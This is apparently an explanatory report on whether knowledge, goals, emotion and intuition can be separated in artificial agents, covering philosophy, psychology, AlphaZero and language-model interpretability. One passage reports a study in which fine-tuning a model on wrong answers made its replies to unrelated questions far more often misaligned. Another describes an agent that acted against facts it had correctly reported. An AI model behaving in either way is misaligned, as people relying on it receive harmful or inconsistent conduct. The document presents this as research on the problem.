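# Separating thinking from feelings and goals in artificial agents

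## The three divisions and what it would mean to separate them

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve some end. Examples include a chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner and a language model that books flights. People who design such systems often divide the agent's mind in two, and they have done so in three different ways. The first separates logic, which draws inferences in steps, from intuition, which judges quickly without visible steps. The second separates intellect from emotion. The third separates knowledge, or what the agent takes to be true, from goals, or what its choices aim at.

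These three divisions are distinct, though they are easy to confuse as a single split between logic, intellect and knowledge on one side and intuition, emotion and goals on the other. An intuition can be unemotional, as when a fluent reader spots a misspelt word at a glance and feels nothing. Step-by-step reasoning can produce an emotion, as when a man adds up his debts line by line and is frightened by the total. A person can also pursue a goal with little emotion, as when someone pays into a pension every month for forty years and rarely feels anything about it. Evidence about one division therefore does not settle questions about another. For example, even if people make bad decisions after an injury has blunted their emotions, an engineer might still be able to keep a machine's knowledge separate from its goals.

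### The vocabulary, with one robot as the example

Take a household robot with a nearly flat battery. It is in the kitchen, and its charger stands in the hall.

*Cognition* is the set of processes by which the robot forms, stores and uses information about the world: perception, memory, inference and planning. *Cognitive agents architecture and theory (CAAT)* uses the word more broadly to include motivation and emotion, so that it covers whatever selects the agent's next action. This report uses the narrower definition because the broader one makes it impossible to ask whether cognition can run without emotion. Within cognition, the robot uses its *world model* to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, such as arriving in the hall after driving through the kitchen door. Its *belief state* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world,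 given all it has observed and done, such as an 80% probability that the door is open and a 20% probability that it is shut.

The robot's *goal* is what its choices are directed at, here a charged battery. Formal models write a goal as a reward, a cost or a utility function. A *reward* is the number a learning agent receives for a state or action, and training adjusts the agent to accumulate more of it. Suppose the robot receives −1 for every minute away from the charger. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state. With the door open, the charger is four minutes away, so the value of being in the kitchen is −4. If someone shuts the door permanently, the robot has to go through the living room, which takes nine minutes. Once it has learned this, the value is −9, although the reward is unchanged. A habit of circling the table before leaving would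 also lower the value. Because a value function depends on the goal, the layout of the flat and the robot's own conduct, calling it "what the robot wants" can be confusing. A *policy* is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps the robot's information to its actions.

*Affect* is the family of states that register how good, bad or urgent something is for an agent, and *valence* is how positive or negative such a state is. A low-battery signal that grows until it takes priority over the robot's cleaning would be an affect-like state with negative valence. An *emotion* is a short affective state about something in particular, such as alarm at a shut door. A *mood* lasts longer and has no single object. For example, after several collisions the robot might drive cautiously everywhere. *Appraisal* is the evaluation of an event against the agent's concerns, such as how much the shut door matters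 and whether the robot can do anything about it.

None of this implies that the robot feels anything. Ventura (2009), in *Emotions*, borrows a scheme that distinguishes emotion as outward expression, bodily change, influence on thinking and subjective experience. A machine might have the influence on thinking without the experience. The terms also vary between designs. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, reserve "feelings" for affect before an action and "emotions" for affect after it.

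### Where the divisions came from

The opposition of reason and emotion goes back at least to Plato, who described a lasting struggle between them. Hume argued against that tradition in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), claiming that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what will pay his debt. A person can learn by reasoning about causes which means lead to which end, but this won't move him to act if he is indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason alone cannot stop an action either, because holding back an impulse takes an opposing impulse, which reason cannot produce.

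In Hume's account, when someone appears to master a passion by reason, another passion has overcome it. Some desires, such as kindness to children, "produce little emotion in the mind", so people mistake them for reason. Hume therefore separates knowledge from motive rather than intellect from felt emotion, since a calm desire is a motive with hardly any feeling in it.

Hume also conceded that a desire based on a belief ends when the belief does, which matters for any later test. He may want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but he stops wanting it once somebody convinces him he is mistaken. Similarly, the robot heads for the kitchen door only to reach the charger, so it should stop heading there when it learns that the door is shut. If its knowledge and goals are separate, it must still aim to charge its battery.

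Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that belief alone cannot produce action and that a desire is also needed. Whether Hume himself held this view is a separate question, and *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* concludes that he has no place in the modern debates it considers. Philosophers today most often draw the contrast between belief and desire by *direction of fit*. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket (Thompson 1998, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*). Beliefs work like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. According to *Direction of Fit* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, some philosophers have hoped to base Hume's claim about motivation on this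 difference.

This picture has proved hard to turn into a definition. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that, roughly, a belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the road looks wet to the person who holds it, whereas a desire for a dry road tends to persist and to dispose the person to make the road dry. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver sees a shimmering puddle on hot tarmac and goes on believing the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting this as they start to lose. Requiring that the driver accept what she sees would exclude the first case, but accepting it means believing it, so the definition of belief would be circular. Sobel and Copp add that intentions, hopes and fears are arguably neither beliefs nor desires, so an emotion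 such as fear has no clear place in the scheme.

Their objection shows that the contrast fails as a definition, but the contrast is still useful as a rough guide. Sorting a machine's internal states by watching which ones change in response to evidence could therefore lead to mistakes. For example, if a robot dismisses a camera reading as glare, it leaves its map entry unchanged, but that entry is still a belief.

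Early artificial intelligence research adopted a version of this division. McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed an "advice taker", a program that would reason in formal logic. Its user would describe the situation in declarative sentences and state what they wanted in a few imperatives. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, then split intelligence into an "epistemological" part, which represents the world, and a "heuristic" part, which solves the problem and decides what to do. The experimenter gives their reasoning program its goals, which are stored as sentences alongside its beliefs. The scheme does not include emotion. McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that they had taken the structure from introspection and that people "may only think" they use facts.

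Ventura complains that much of the field tacitly assumed that the mind can be divided into reason and emotion, without arguing for it. He allows for exceptions, including Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1967 that emotion could serve as an interrupt system for a machine with several goals.

### Three senses of "separable"

Two parts of an agent are *separable in description* if a theory can state each without the other, however the agent is built. For example, an observer might say that a robot's goal is a charged battery and that it believes the charger is in the hall. These statements are independent, and the observer can use them together to predict the robot's behavior accurately, even if the robot runs on a single network that turns camera images into wheel commands and nothing inside it corresponds to either statement alone.

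Parts of an agent are *separable in design* if engineers can build, train or replace them independently without loss of performance. One way to test this is to have one team build a robot's map of a flat and another specify its task, with neither knowing the other's work, then join the two and compare the result with the best robot anyone could build as a whole. The mapmakers can record everything if the robot has ample memory. But if it can store only ten facts about the flat, they need to know whether it will be looking for chargers or for dirty floors, and working separately starts to reduce performance.

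Two parts of a running system are *separable in operation* if one can change while the other stays the same. *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) sets out the logic of this test for minds and brains. The test requires two interventions, one that changes part A but not part B, and one that changes B but not A. For the robot, moving the charger to the bedroom should change the map but not the goal, and ordering it to go to the window instead should change the goal but not the map.

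An experiment by Osman and colleagues, one of Sternberg's examples, illustrates what good evidence looks like. People saw a letter or a digit on the left or right of a display. They used its position to choose which hand to respond with, and its type to decide whether to respond at all. Electrical recordings over the motor cortex timed each decision separately. An awkward rule linking position to hand delayed the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and the decision to respond by about 3. Letters that were hard to tell from digits delayed the decision to respond by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by 2.5.

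Sternberg is cautious about this apparent separation. There were six participants, and the effect measured at 2.5 milliseconds could be as large as 15. Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one. The remedy is to set a threshold below which an effect is negligible, and then show that the true effect is below it.

Sternberg makes two more points that also apply to agents. First, some measures are composite. The robot's journey time depends on both its map and its goal, so we can learn little about either from it until we know how they combine. Second, processes can be separate at one time and not at another. In a study of word recognition by John Kounios, two influences on brain activity interacted substantially between 400 and 600 milliseconds after a word, then added together between 600 and 800 milliseconds.

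Language models are a current case in which the operational test goes badly. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) gave a model further training on wrong but harmless answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted the misaligned replies, meaning those that a grader judged harmful or otherwise concerning. In mathematics, the share rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. They also implanted single false facts, using either an instruction to assert the falsehood or a coherent story in which it was true. The instruction misaligned the model more than the story did for 11 of the 12 facts. So trying to change what a model says about the world also changed its conduct elsewhere, and did less damage when the model came closer to believing the new claim.

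The experiment shows that one of the most common ways of updating a model is not selective, but it does not establish that belief and goal are inseparable in such models. Sternberg's test requires an intervention aimed at only one part, and nothing confines this kind of training to the model's beliefs. The experiment also measured conduct rather than goals.

### What hangs on the answer for a builder

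The first reason to separate the three divisions is repair. When an agent does the wrong thing, its builder needs to know whether it had the facts wrong, preferred the wrong outcome, or failed to act on its beliefs and preferences. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a calculation, which the robot example illustrates. Going by the door takes 4 minutes if it is open and, say, 12 if it is shut and the robot must turn back. The robot is 80% confident that the door is open, so by its own beliefs this route takes 5.6 minutes on average. The detour always takes 9. A robot that takes the detour therefore loses 3.4 minutes on average compared with the best choice given its beliefs, and this loss is the belief–action gap. Knowing for certain whether the door was open would reduce the average from 5.6 minutes to 5, so ignorance accounts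 for another 0.6.

Okcu and colleagues applied the measure to a language model moving through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. When the model reasoned before moving, the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the beliefs they could decode became vaguer. In three wall collisions they examined, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked but went that way anyway.

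Part of the measured gap may come from errors in the estimated preferences, which predicted the model's moves in only 45% of fresh cases after reasoning, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four moves. The collisions are harder to explain this way. They suggest that an agent can have the relevant fact available and still not use it, in which case supplying better facts would be the wrong fix.

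Separation also matters for replacing a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and that "goal" and "belief" still lack precise mathematical definitions. Some designs store the two separately. In *CEAA* (2026), an architecture for embodied agents, beliefs, desires and intentions are distinct elements, and the agent may drop an intention when its beliefs change significantly. In such a design, a builder can at least find the goal in order to edit it. A robot with only a trained policy has no separate goal to edit, and if its reward changes, its old habits persist until further training gradually removes them. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, does not show that a running system can be changed from one combination to another.

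A more ambitious hope is to build a system that has knowledge but no preferences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to train a predictor only on a fixed body of data and prior assumptions, so that the effects of its answers on the world never feed back into its training. Any agency the system needs would sit in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor as its gatekeeper. The proposal rests on the claim that a predictor trained this way is highly unlikely to develop preferences. Claiming that prediction and preference can be separated by design is much stronger than saying that they are different concepts.

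Finally, a builder would like to know whether emotion can be left out. Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks gave their social robots one system to interpret the world and another, an emotion system, to judge whether events were good or bad for the robot. In *Genes, affect, and reason*, Moss (2016) reports the argument that a machine free to act in a changing world needs the second system because it has endless things to notice and do, and must have some way to narrow them down. Moss thinks the result is affect in name only, since human emotions grew out of survival, courtship and child-rearing, which robots lack. He may well be right, but the engineering argument would still hold, because it requires only a way to narrow the options. We would need evidence to tell whether that mechanism has to resemble emotion or whether a well-chosen goal and a good planner would be enough.

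## Logic and intuition as two kinds of reasoning

In psychology, *dual-process theory* holds that people have two kinds of thinking: intuition, which is fast and effortless, and logical reasoning, which is slow and effortful. A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* is 5 cents. On the usual account, the answer of 10 cents comes from intuition, and the few people who answer correctly have noticed the error and corrected it by reasoning.

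### What distinguishes the two kinds of thinking

Psychologists have proposed many versions of the theory since the 1970s, and Keith Stanovich had counted 23 by 2004. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, list the properties that theorists most often assign to each kind of thinking, including these:

| | Intuitive thinking | Reflective thinking |
|---|---|---|
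| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Order | Many processes at once | One step after another |
| Awareness | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Content | Tied to a context | Abstract |
| Answers | Biased | Correct by the standards of logic or probability |
| Relation to cognitive ability | Independent | Better in people of higher ability |

Many writers call intuition System 1 and logic System 2. Some versions of this division also include emotion. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Epstein's 1994 theory contrasted a rational system free of emotion with an experiential system driven by it. His theory thus merges the division between logic and intuition with the one between intellect and emotion.

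The main objection to the theory is that the properties in each column do not reliably occur together. Keren and Schul pointed out that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Even the bat-and-ball error fits the table badly. People who answer 10 cents can often explain that they subtracted $1.00 from $1.10, so a supposedly nonconscious answer involved a conscious step. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or properties allow 64 combinations, but a strict version of the theory permits only two. Osman argued that a single system whose representations vary by degree would explain the evidence equally well.

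Evans and Stanovich accept much of this. They reply that no particular theory requires all the properties to go together, and that a single property would be enough to separate the two kinds of thinking if it were always present in one and always absent from the other. They propose that only reflective thinking requires *working memory*, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Reflective thinking also involves *cognitive decoupling*, which means keeping a supposition apart from one's beliefs. Someone who wonders what to do if the last train is cancelled has to work out the consequences without starting to believe that it has been cancelled. An intuitive process runs whenever its trigger appears. On this account, the two kinds of thinking often differ in speed, awareness and correctness, but they don't have to differ in every case.

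By this definition, intuition includes several different kinds of process: specialised processes that may be innate, associations people learn without noticing, some regulation of emotion, and skills practised until they become automatic. Evans and Stanovich have therefore stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2, which suggest that there are exactly two systems.

Some of the evidence for two kinds of reasoning comes from experiments that set logic against belief. In 1983 Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71% of people accepted arguments of this kind. Only 10% accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion was unbelievable. For valid arguments, 89%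 accepted a believable conclusion and 56% accepted an unbelievable one. So both logic and belief affected the answers.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer say this shows only a conflict between two rules, which a single process could apply. Evans and Stanovich agree that conflict alone proves little. They put more weight on later experiments in which people had to answer quickly or do a second task that occupied working memory. Logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief grew. If the pressure had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened the influence of both logic and belief. Brain imaging also shows different regions active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief.

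The experiments on time pressure are good evidence that reasoning can fail while intuition keeps working. But they do not fully meet Sternberg's test, because each answer depends on both reasoning and belief. The growing influence of belief could mean that intuition changed, or that reasoning did less to override it. It is also unclear how much the narrower theory differs from its rivals. In Evans and Stanovich's model, intuition supplies a default answer and reflection sometimes replaces it. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, argues that this looks much like the single-process account they reject.

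### People whose first answer is right

If reflection serves to correct intuition, people who finish with the right answer should mostly have started with a wrong one. Bago and De Neys tested this in *Fast logic?* (2017) by asking people to answer every problem twice. They limited deliberation on the first answer with measures such as a tight deadline and a second task that took up working memory. For the final answer, people had unlimited time and no second task. *Fast logic?* reports four such experiments, and *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven more studies on the bat-and-ball problem.

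Correct final answers were infrequent, but *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* reports that in more than half of these cases across the published experiments, the person's first answer was already correct. Even so, most first answers can be wrong. Suppose 20 people out of 100 end with the correct answer, 5 cents, and 12 of those 20, but nobody else, gave it at the start. Then 60% of the people who ended up right were right from the start, although 88 of the 100 began with a wrong answer.

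This evidence undermines the picture of reasoning as the correction of bad intuitions. It is less of a problem for Evans and Stanovich's definition, since they already held that intuition can produce right answers and reflection can produce biased ones. The first answers also may not have been purely intuitive. A deadline and a second task limit deliberation without ruling it out, and a person who is quick at algebra might still deliberate briefly.

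People also differ in what comes to them intuitively. Suppose a group contains 95 drivers and 5 librarians, and one member, picked at random, is quiet and bookish. The stereotype suggests a librarian, while the proportions favour a driver. On the standard account, using the stereotype is intuitive and using the proportions takes effort. But Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that for people with high cognitive capacity, statistical information interfered when they were trying to judge by belief, which suggests that the probabilities came to them more readily than the stereotype. Practice could explain this, since people may come to apply a rule automatically that they once had to work through. An answer can therefore be logical without being deliberate. It is logical if it follows from the information given, and deliberate if the person used working memory to reach it.

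Accounts differ on what makes people stop and deliberate. Evans and Stanovich point to a feeling of rightness. People who are confident in their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) points to a conflict between candidate answers, and presents this as in line with De Neys's recent revisions of dual-process theory. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, both 5 cents and 10 cents may come to mind, which leaves the person uncertain. On this account, deliberation is a learned habit for resolving the uncertainty, and consists of a longer chain of the same kind of steps that produce a quick answer. The theory is modelled on language models, so it shows that a single process could produce both quick answers and deliberation, but not that it does so in people.

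### Hand-written algorithms and machine learning

Logic can be compared to a hand-written algorithm, and intuition to machine learning. A programmer who writes rules for finding cats in photographs might start with ears and whiskers, but those rules will fail when the cat faces away. Training a neural network on labelled photographs instead adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network labels them well, and nobody has to define a cat. The analogy explains why people can recognise a cat, or an injustice, without being able to say how. It also explains why bad intuitions are hard to correct. An engineer can find and fix a faulty line of code, but a trained network usually needs more training, much as a person needs more experience. The analogy also fits systems that combine the two, such as a court, where a judge uses both written law and intuition gained from experience.

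The analogy fails as an account of what the two kinds of thinking are. As Evans has argued, anything automatic that a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so following rules cannot set logic apart. A deeper problem is that writing and training are ways of making a system, whereas dual-process theory is about ways of running one. A pocket calculator runs on hand-written rules, yet by Evans and Stanovich's definition it works more like intuition because it produces answers without hypothetical thinking. A schoolchild doing long division is deliberating, but learned the procedure from examples and practice. Similarly, language models get their ability to write out algebra from training.

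### AlphaZero: search that trains intuition

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) likens fast thinking to model-free learning, in which an agent learns which actions tend to bring reward and takes them without looking ahead. It likens slow thinking to planning with a model when choosing an action. The analogy fits AlphaZero well, because that program, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, combines a trained network with hand-written search.

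When AlphaZero plays chess, its network immediately outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Suppose it gives 60% to capturing a knight and 10% to retreating a bishop. The search program then uses the rules of chess to explore what could follow, concentrating on moves the network rates highly and running the network again on each new position. If the search shows that capturing the knight loses the queen three moves later, it turns to other moves, and by the end 70% of its explorations might begin with the bishop's retreat. AlphaZero chooses its move based on how many explorations began with each one.

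Training uses the same counts. It adjusts the network so that its immediate output for the retreat in this position moves from 10% towards 70%, and its estimate of the winner moves towards the actual result of the game. In similar positions, the network then favours the retreat before any search. The search starts from a better guess and can find an even better move, which is used to train the network again. A choice that first took deliberation becomes intuitive, as when a chess player no longer has to calculate a familiar trap.

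AlphaZero's network and search are separable in operation but much less so in design. An engineer can lengthen the search without changing the network, replace the network without changing the search code, or remove the search entirely and have the network play alone, though less well. But the network learns its moves from the search, and a search guided by an untrained network would waste most of its computation, so two teams could not train a good network and tune a good search independently.

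### Language models that write out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which resembles slow thinking, but the same network produces both the steps and the answer, without a separate search program. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) therefore treats the resemblance to dual-process theory as one of observable behaviour rather than underlying computation, and adds that language models do not switch between modes on their own the way people do.

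*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* explains how a model could learn to reason even though reasoning earns no reward by itself. It treats a thought as an action that changes the agent's own state of thought, so reward can reinforce thoughts that lead to success, as it does other actions. The analysis shows that whether this happens depends heavily on the policy the agent starts with. On this view, the agent needs a model that can already make some use of its own thoughts, but it doesn't need a second system.

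In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's ability is already present in its base model. They used nine pairs of a reasoning model and the base model it came from. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that produces that behaviour when added. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add.

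Four of the reasoning models had been trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward. For these, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on mathematics problems, while steering only around 5–12% of tokens. It closed only 11% for four others, which had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use abilities it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. However, the reasoning model ran alongside the base model and supplied the timing, so the base model did not achieve the 76% alone. The tests covered only mathematics.

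Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, reached a similar result without running a second model. They used reward to train small fixed vectors that are added to a base model's internal activity, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The vectors produced a large part of the improvement from full training. One of them, in the last layer, acted mostly on the first token of the response, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Part of learning to reason therefore seems to be learning to begin an answer in a way that leads to working it out.

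*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) complicates the view that reasoning training only teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. It examines backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The directions associated with backtracking in a base model and its reasoning counterpart were closely aligned, with a similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical. Adding either direction made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had this effect on the base model. If training taught only timing, the base model should have backtracked too. Training seems to have changed what the model does with a representation it already had.

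None of these findings is evidence of a second reasoner inside the model. Engineers have also tried building one. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which one module predicts tokens, another does abstract reasoning, and the two exchange internal signals instead of text. A single network allowed the same number of extra internal steps performed almost as well as the pair, and sometimes equally well. This is evidence against current two-module designs, though the second module might still prove useful with a better way of exchanging signals.

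### Two kinds of processing in one network

One network can process information in two ways, so looking for a second module may be the wrong approach. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found evidence of this in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they computed the direction of internal activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They use the term *J-space* for the activity that a few of these directions, typically about 25, make up at any one time. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

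These directions affect reasoning that never appears in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, such swaps changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

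Other tasks did not depend on the J-space, even when they used the same information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

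Suppressing the J-space more broadly also impaired some tasks much more than others. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell close to zero. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think that written steps replace part of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. Writing also lets the model do more steps of computation in sequence, since each token passes through a fixed number of layers but the model can keep adding tokens.

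This resembles Evans and Stanovich's distinction more closely than the contrast between a quick answer and a written one does, because flexible reasoning needs a limited workspace and much routine processing does not. Some of that reasoning happens within a single pass through the network, before the model has written anything, so it does not have to be slow, which is consistent with Keren and Schul's objection. The parallel is still loose, because a language model can look back at earlier text and its own earlier activity with little loss, while human working memory fades within seconds.

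Gurnee and colleagues also cannot predict whether a given task will need the J-space. They suggest that a task could be defined as "automatic" for a language model if it does not need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition. Their method finds only concepts that a single token can name, so some tasks that appear not to use a workspace may use a part of it that the method misses.

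Logic and intuition are therefore best distinguished as processes, by whether the reasoning needs a limited workspace. Whether they are also separate parts depends on the agent's design. They are separate in AlphaZero because programmers wrote the search by hand. In a language model, an engineer can disrupt flexible reasoning and leave much automatic processing intact. Separability in operation also requires the reverse, an intervention that disrupts automatic processing and leaves flexible reasoning intact. Such an intervention may be hard to find, because the model relies on automatic processing, such as parsing sentences, to get the content it reasons about.

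## What brain injury and imaging show about emotion in decisions

Some people with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, keep their intelligence but begin to make ruinous decisions. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a typical patient, E.V.R. His memory was intact, and he solved ethical dilemmas about as well as healthy people when an experimenter described the dilemmas to him. But in his own life he repeatedly made decisions against his interests and did not learn from the results. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) adds that such patients struggle to plan a working day or choose suitable friends, and often lose money and social standing. They also feel and show less emotion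 than before the injury.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio inferred that the loss of emotion helps cause the bad decisions. His *somatic marker hypothesis* holds that bodily reactions to past outcomes influence later choices, often before a person has finished deliberating. Suppose a woman invests her savings in a friend's restaurant and loses them, and her heart pounds and her stomach tightens. Several areas of her brain store the facts, while her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between this kind of situation and that bodily state.

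Two years later, another friend offers her a share in a bar. She recalls the relevant facts, and at almost the same time the stored link reactivates the bodily state. In what Damasio calls the *body loop*, her heart and stomach react again and her brain registers the change. In the *"as if" body loop*, the brain areas that sense the body adopt the same pattern without any change in the body itself. Damasio thinks people may use the "as if" loop more often than the body loop.

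The bodily pattern marks the investment as bad. It works as an alarm if she notices it, and it can still bias her thinking if she doesn't, for example through the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Either way, she can reject some options quickly, which leaves fewer to compare by reasoning. Damasio argues that without markers, the options look virtually equal. She would then have to reason through every pairing of option and outcome, which is slow and may leave out what she has learned from experience.

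The hypothesis implies that intellect and emotion are partly separate in the brain, because it assumes that an injury can remove the link to bodily states and leave knowledge of the facts intact. According to the hypothesis, though, knowing the facts is not enough for good decisions when outcomes are uncertain.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara and his colleagues designed a card game to reproduce the patients' difficulty in the laboratory. Players receive $2,000 in play money and choose cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much as they can. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The players do not know the schedule of penalties or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

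| Deck | Gain on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Bechara and colleagues compared E.V.R. and similar patients (four men and two women) with 44 healthy people and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, often went back to A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. The nine with other injuries did just as well. E.V.R. and the patients like him kept returning to A and B. E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month later and twice more after that, whereas healthy people improved with practice.

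After a large penalty, the patients avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but then they went back to it. In a version of the task with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the penalties influenced them more than the rewards. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

Researchers next looked for the markers themselves. Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports measurements of this *skin conductance* in 7 patients and 12 controls. As the game went on, healthy players began to respond in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients did not respond in advance, although they responded normally after losing money.

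A marker could still be a by-product of reasoning, if players first worked out which decks were bad and then reacted to that knowledge. To test this, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues stopped the game after 20 cards, and then every 10 cards, to ask players everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it (*Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, 1997). Healthy players expressed a hunch about the risky decks at around card 50 on average, and those who could eventually explain the game did so at around card 80. Their anticipatory responses and their preference for the good decks both seemed to begin before the hunch. Some healthy players chose well without ever being able to explain the game, while some patients explained it correctly but still chose badly.

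### What the players knew

The claim that the body's signals came before knowledge depends on how well those questions measured knowledge. When a question is vague, people often leave out what they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, ran the game with two groups of 20 students. One group answered the original questions and had results similar to those of 1997. The other group rated each deck, estimated its average result and said which deck they would choose if they could use only one from then on.

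At every stage from card 20 onward, most students in the second group could identify one of the decks that had given them the best results so far. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. The students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland claim that no unconscious signal is needed to explain the good choices, though they do not claim that conscious knowledge caused them. They also point out that the preference for good decks before any hunch in the 1997 data was not statistically significant.

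They did not measure skin conductance, so bodily signals might still have come first. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated the experiment with 32 people and this time measured skin conductance. Most participants knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and before that point their anticipatory responses did not differ between good and bad decks. This is limited evidence against the 1997 sequence, because the study was small. Fernie and Tunney did find stronger responses after penalties from the bad decks in this early period, though only in participants who showed knowledge of the game. These reactions might help people learn, or they might be stronger only because the bad decks have bigger losses.

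The meaning of the anticipatory responses is also unclear. In the original game, the bad decks have both the worst average results and the most variable ones. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks were more variable. Players clearly preferred the good decks and responded more strongly before choosing from them. Damasio's group suggested that these responses reflected a positive bodily state. That may be true, but skin conductance measures arousal, not whether the arousal is pleasant, so the player would need some further signal to decide whether to take the card.

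### Failing to change a preference

Maia and McClelland offer another explanation of the patients' behaviour, which is that they may be unable to reverse a preference they have learned. The bad decks look excellent at first. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists deck B as paying $100 on each of its first eight cards and taking $1,250 only on the ninth, so a player who has learned to like the deck must then learn to avoid it. In an earlier study by Rolls and colleagues, people with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and avoid another. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, these patients could say that the rule had changed but went on responding as before.

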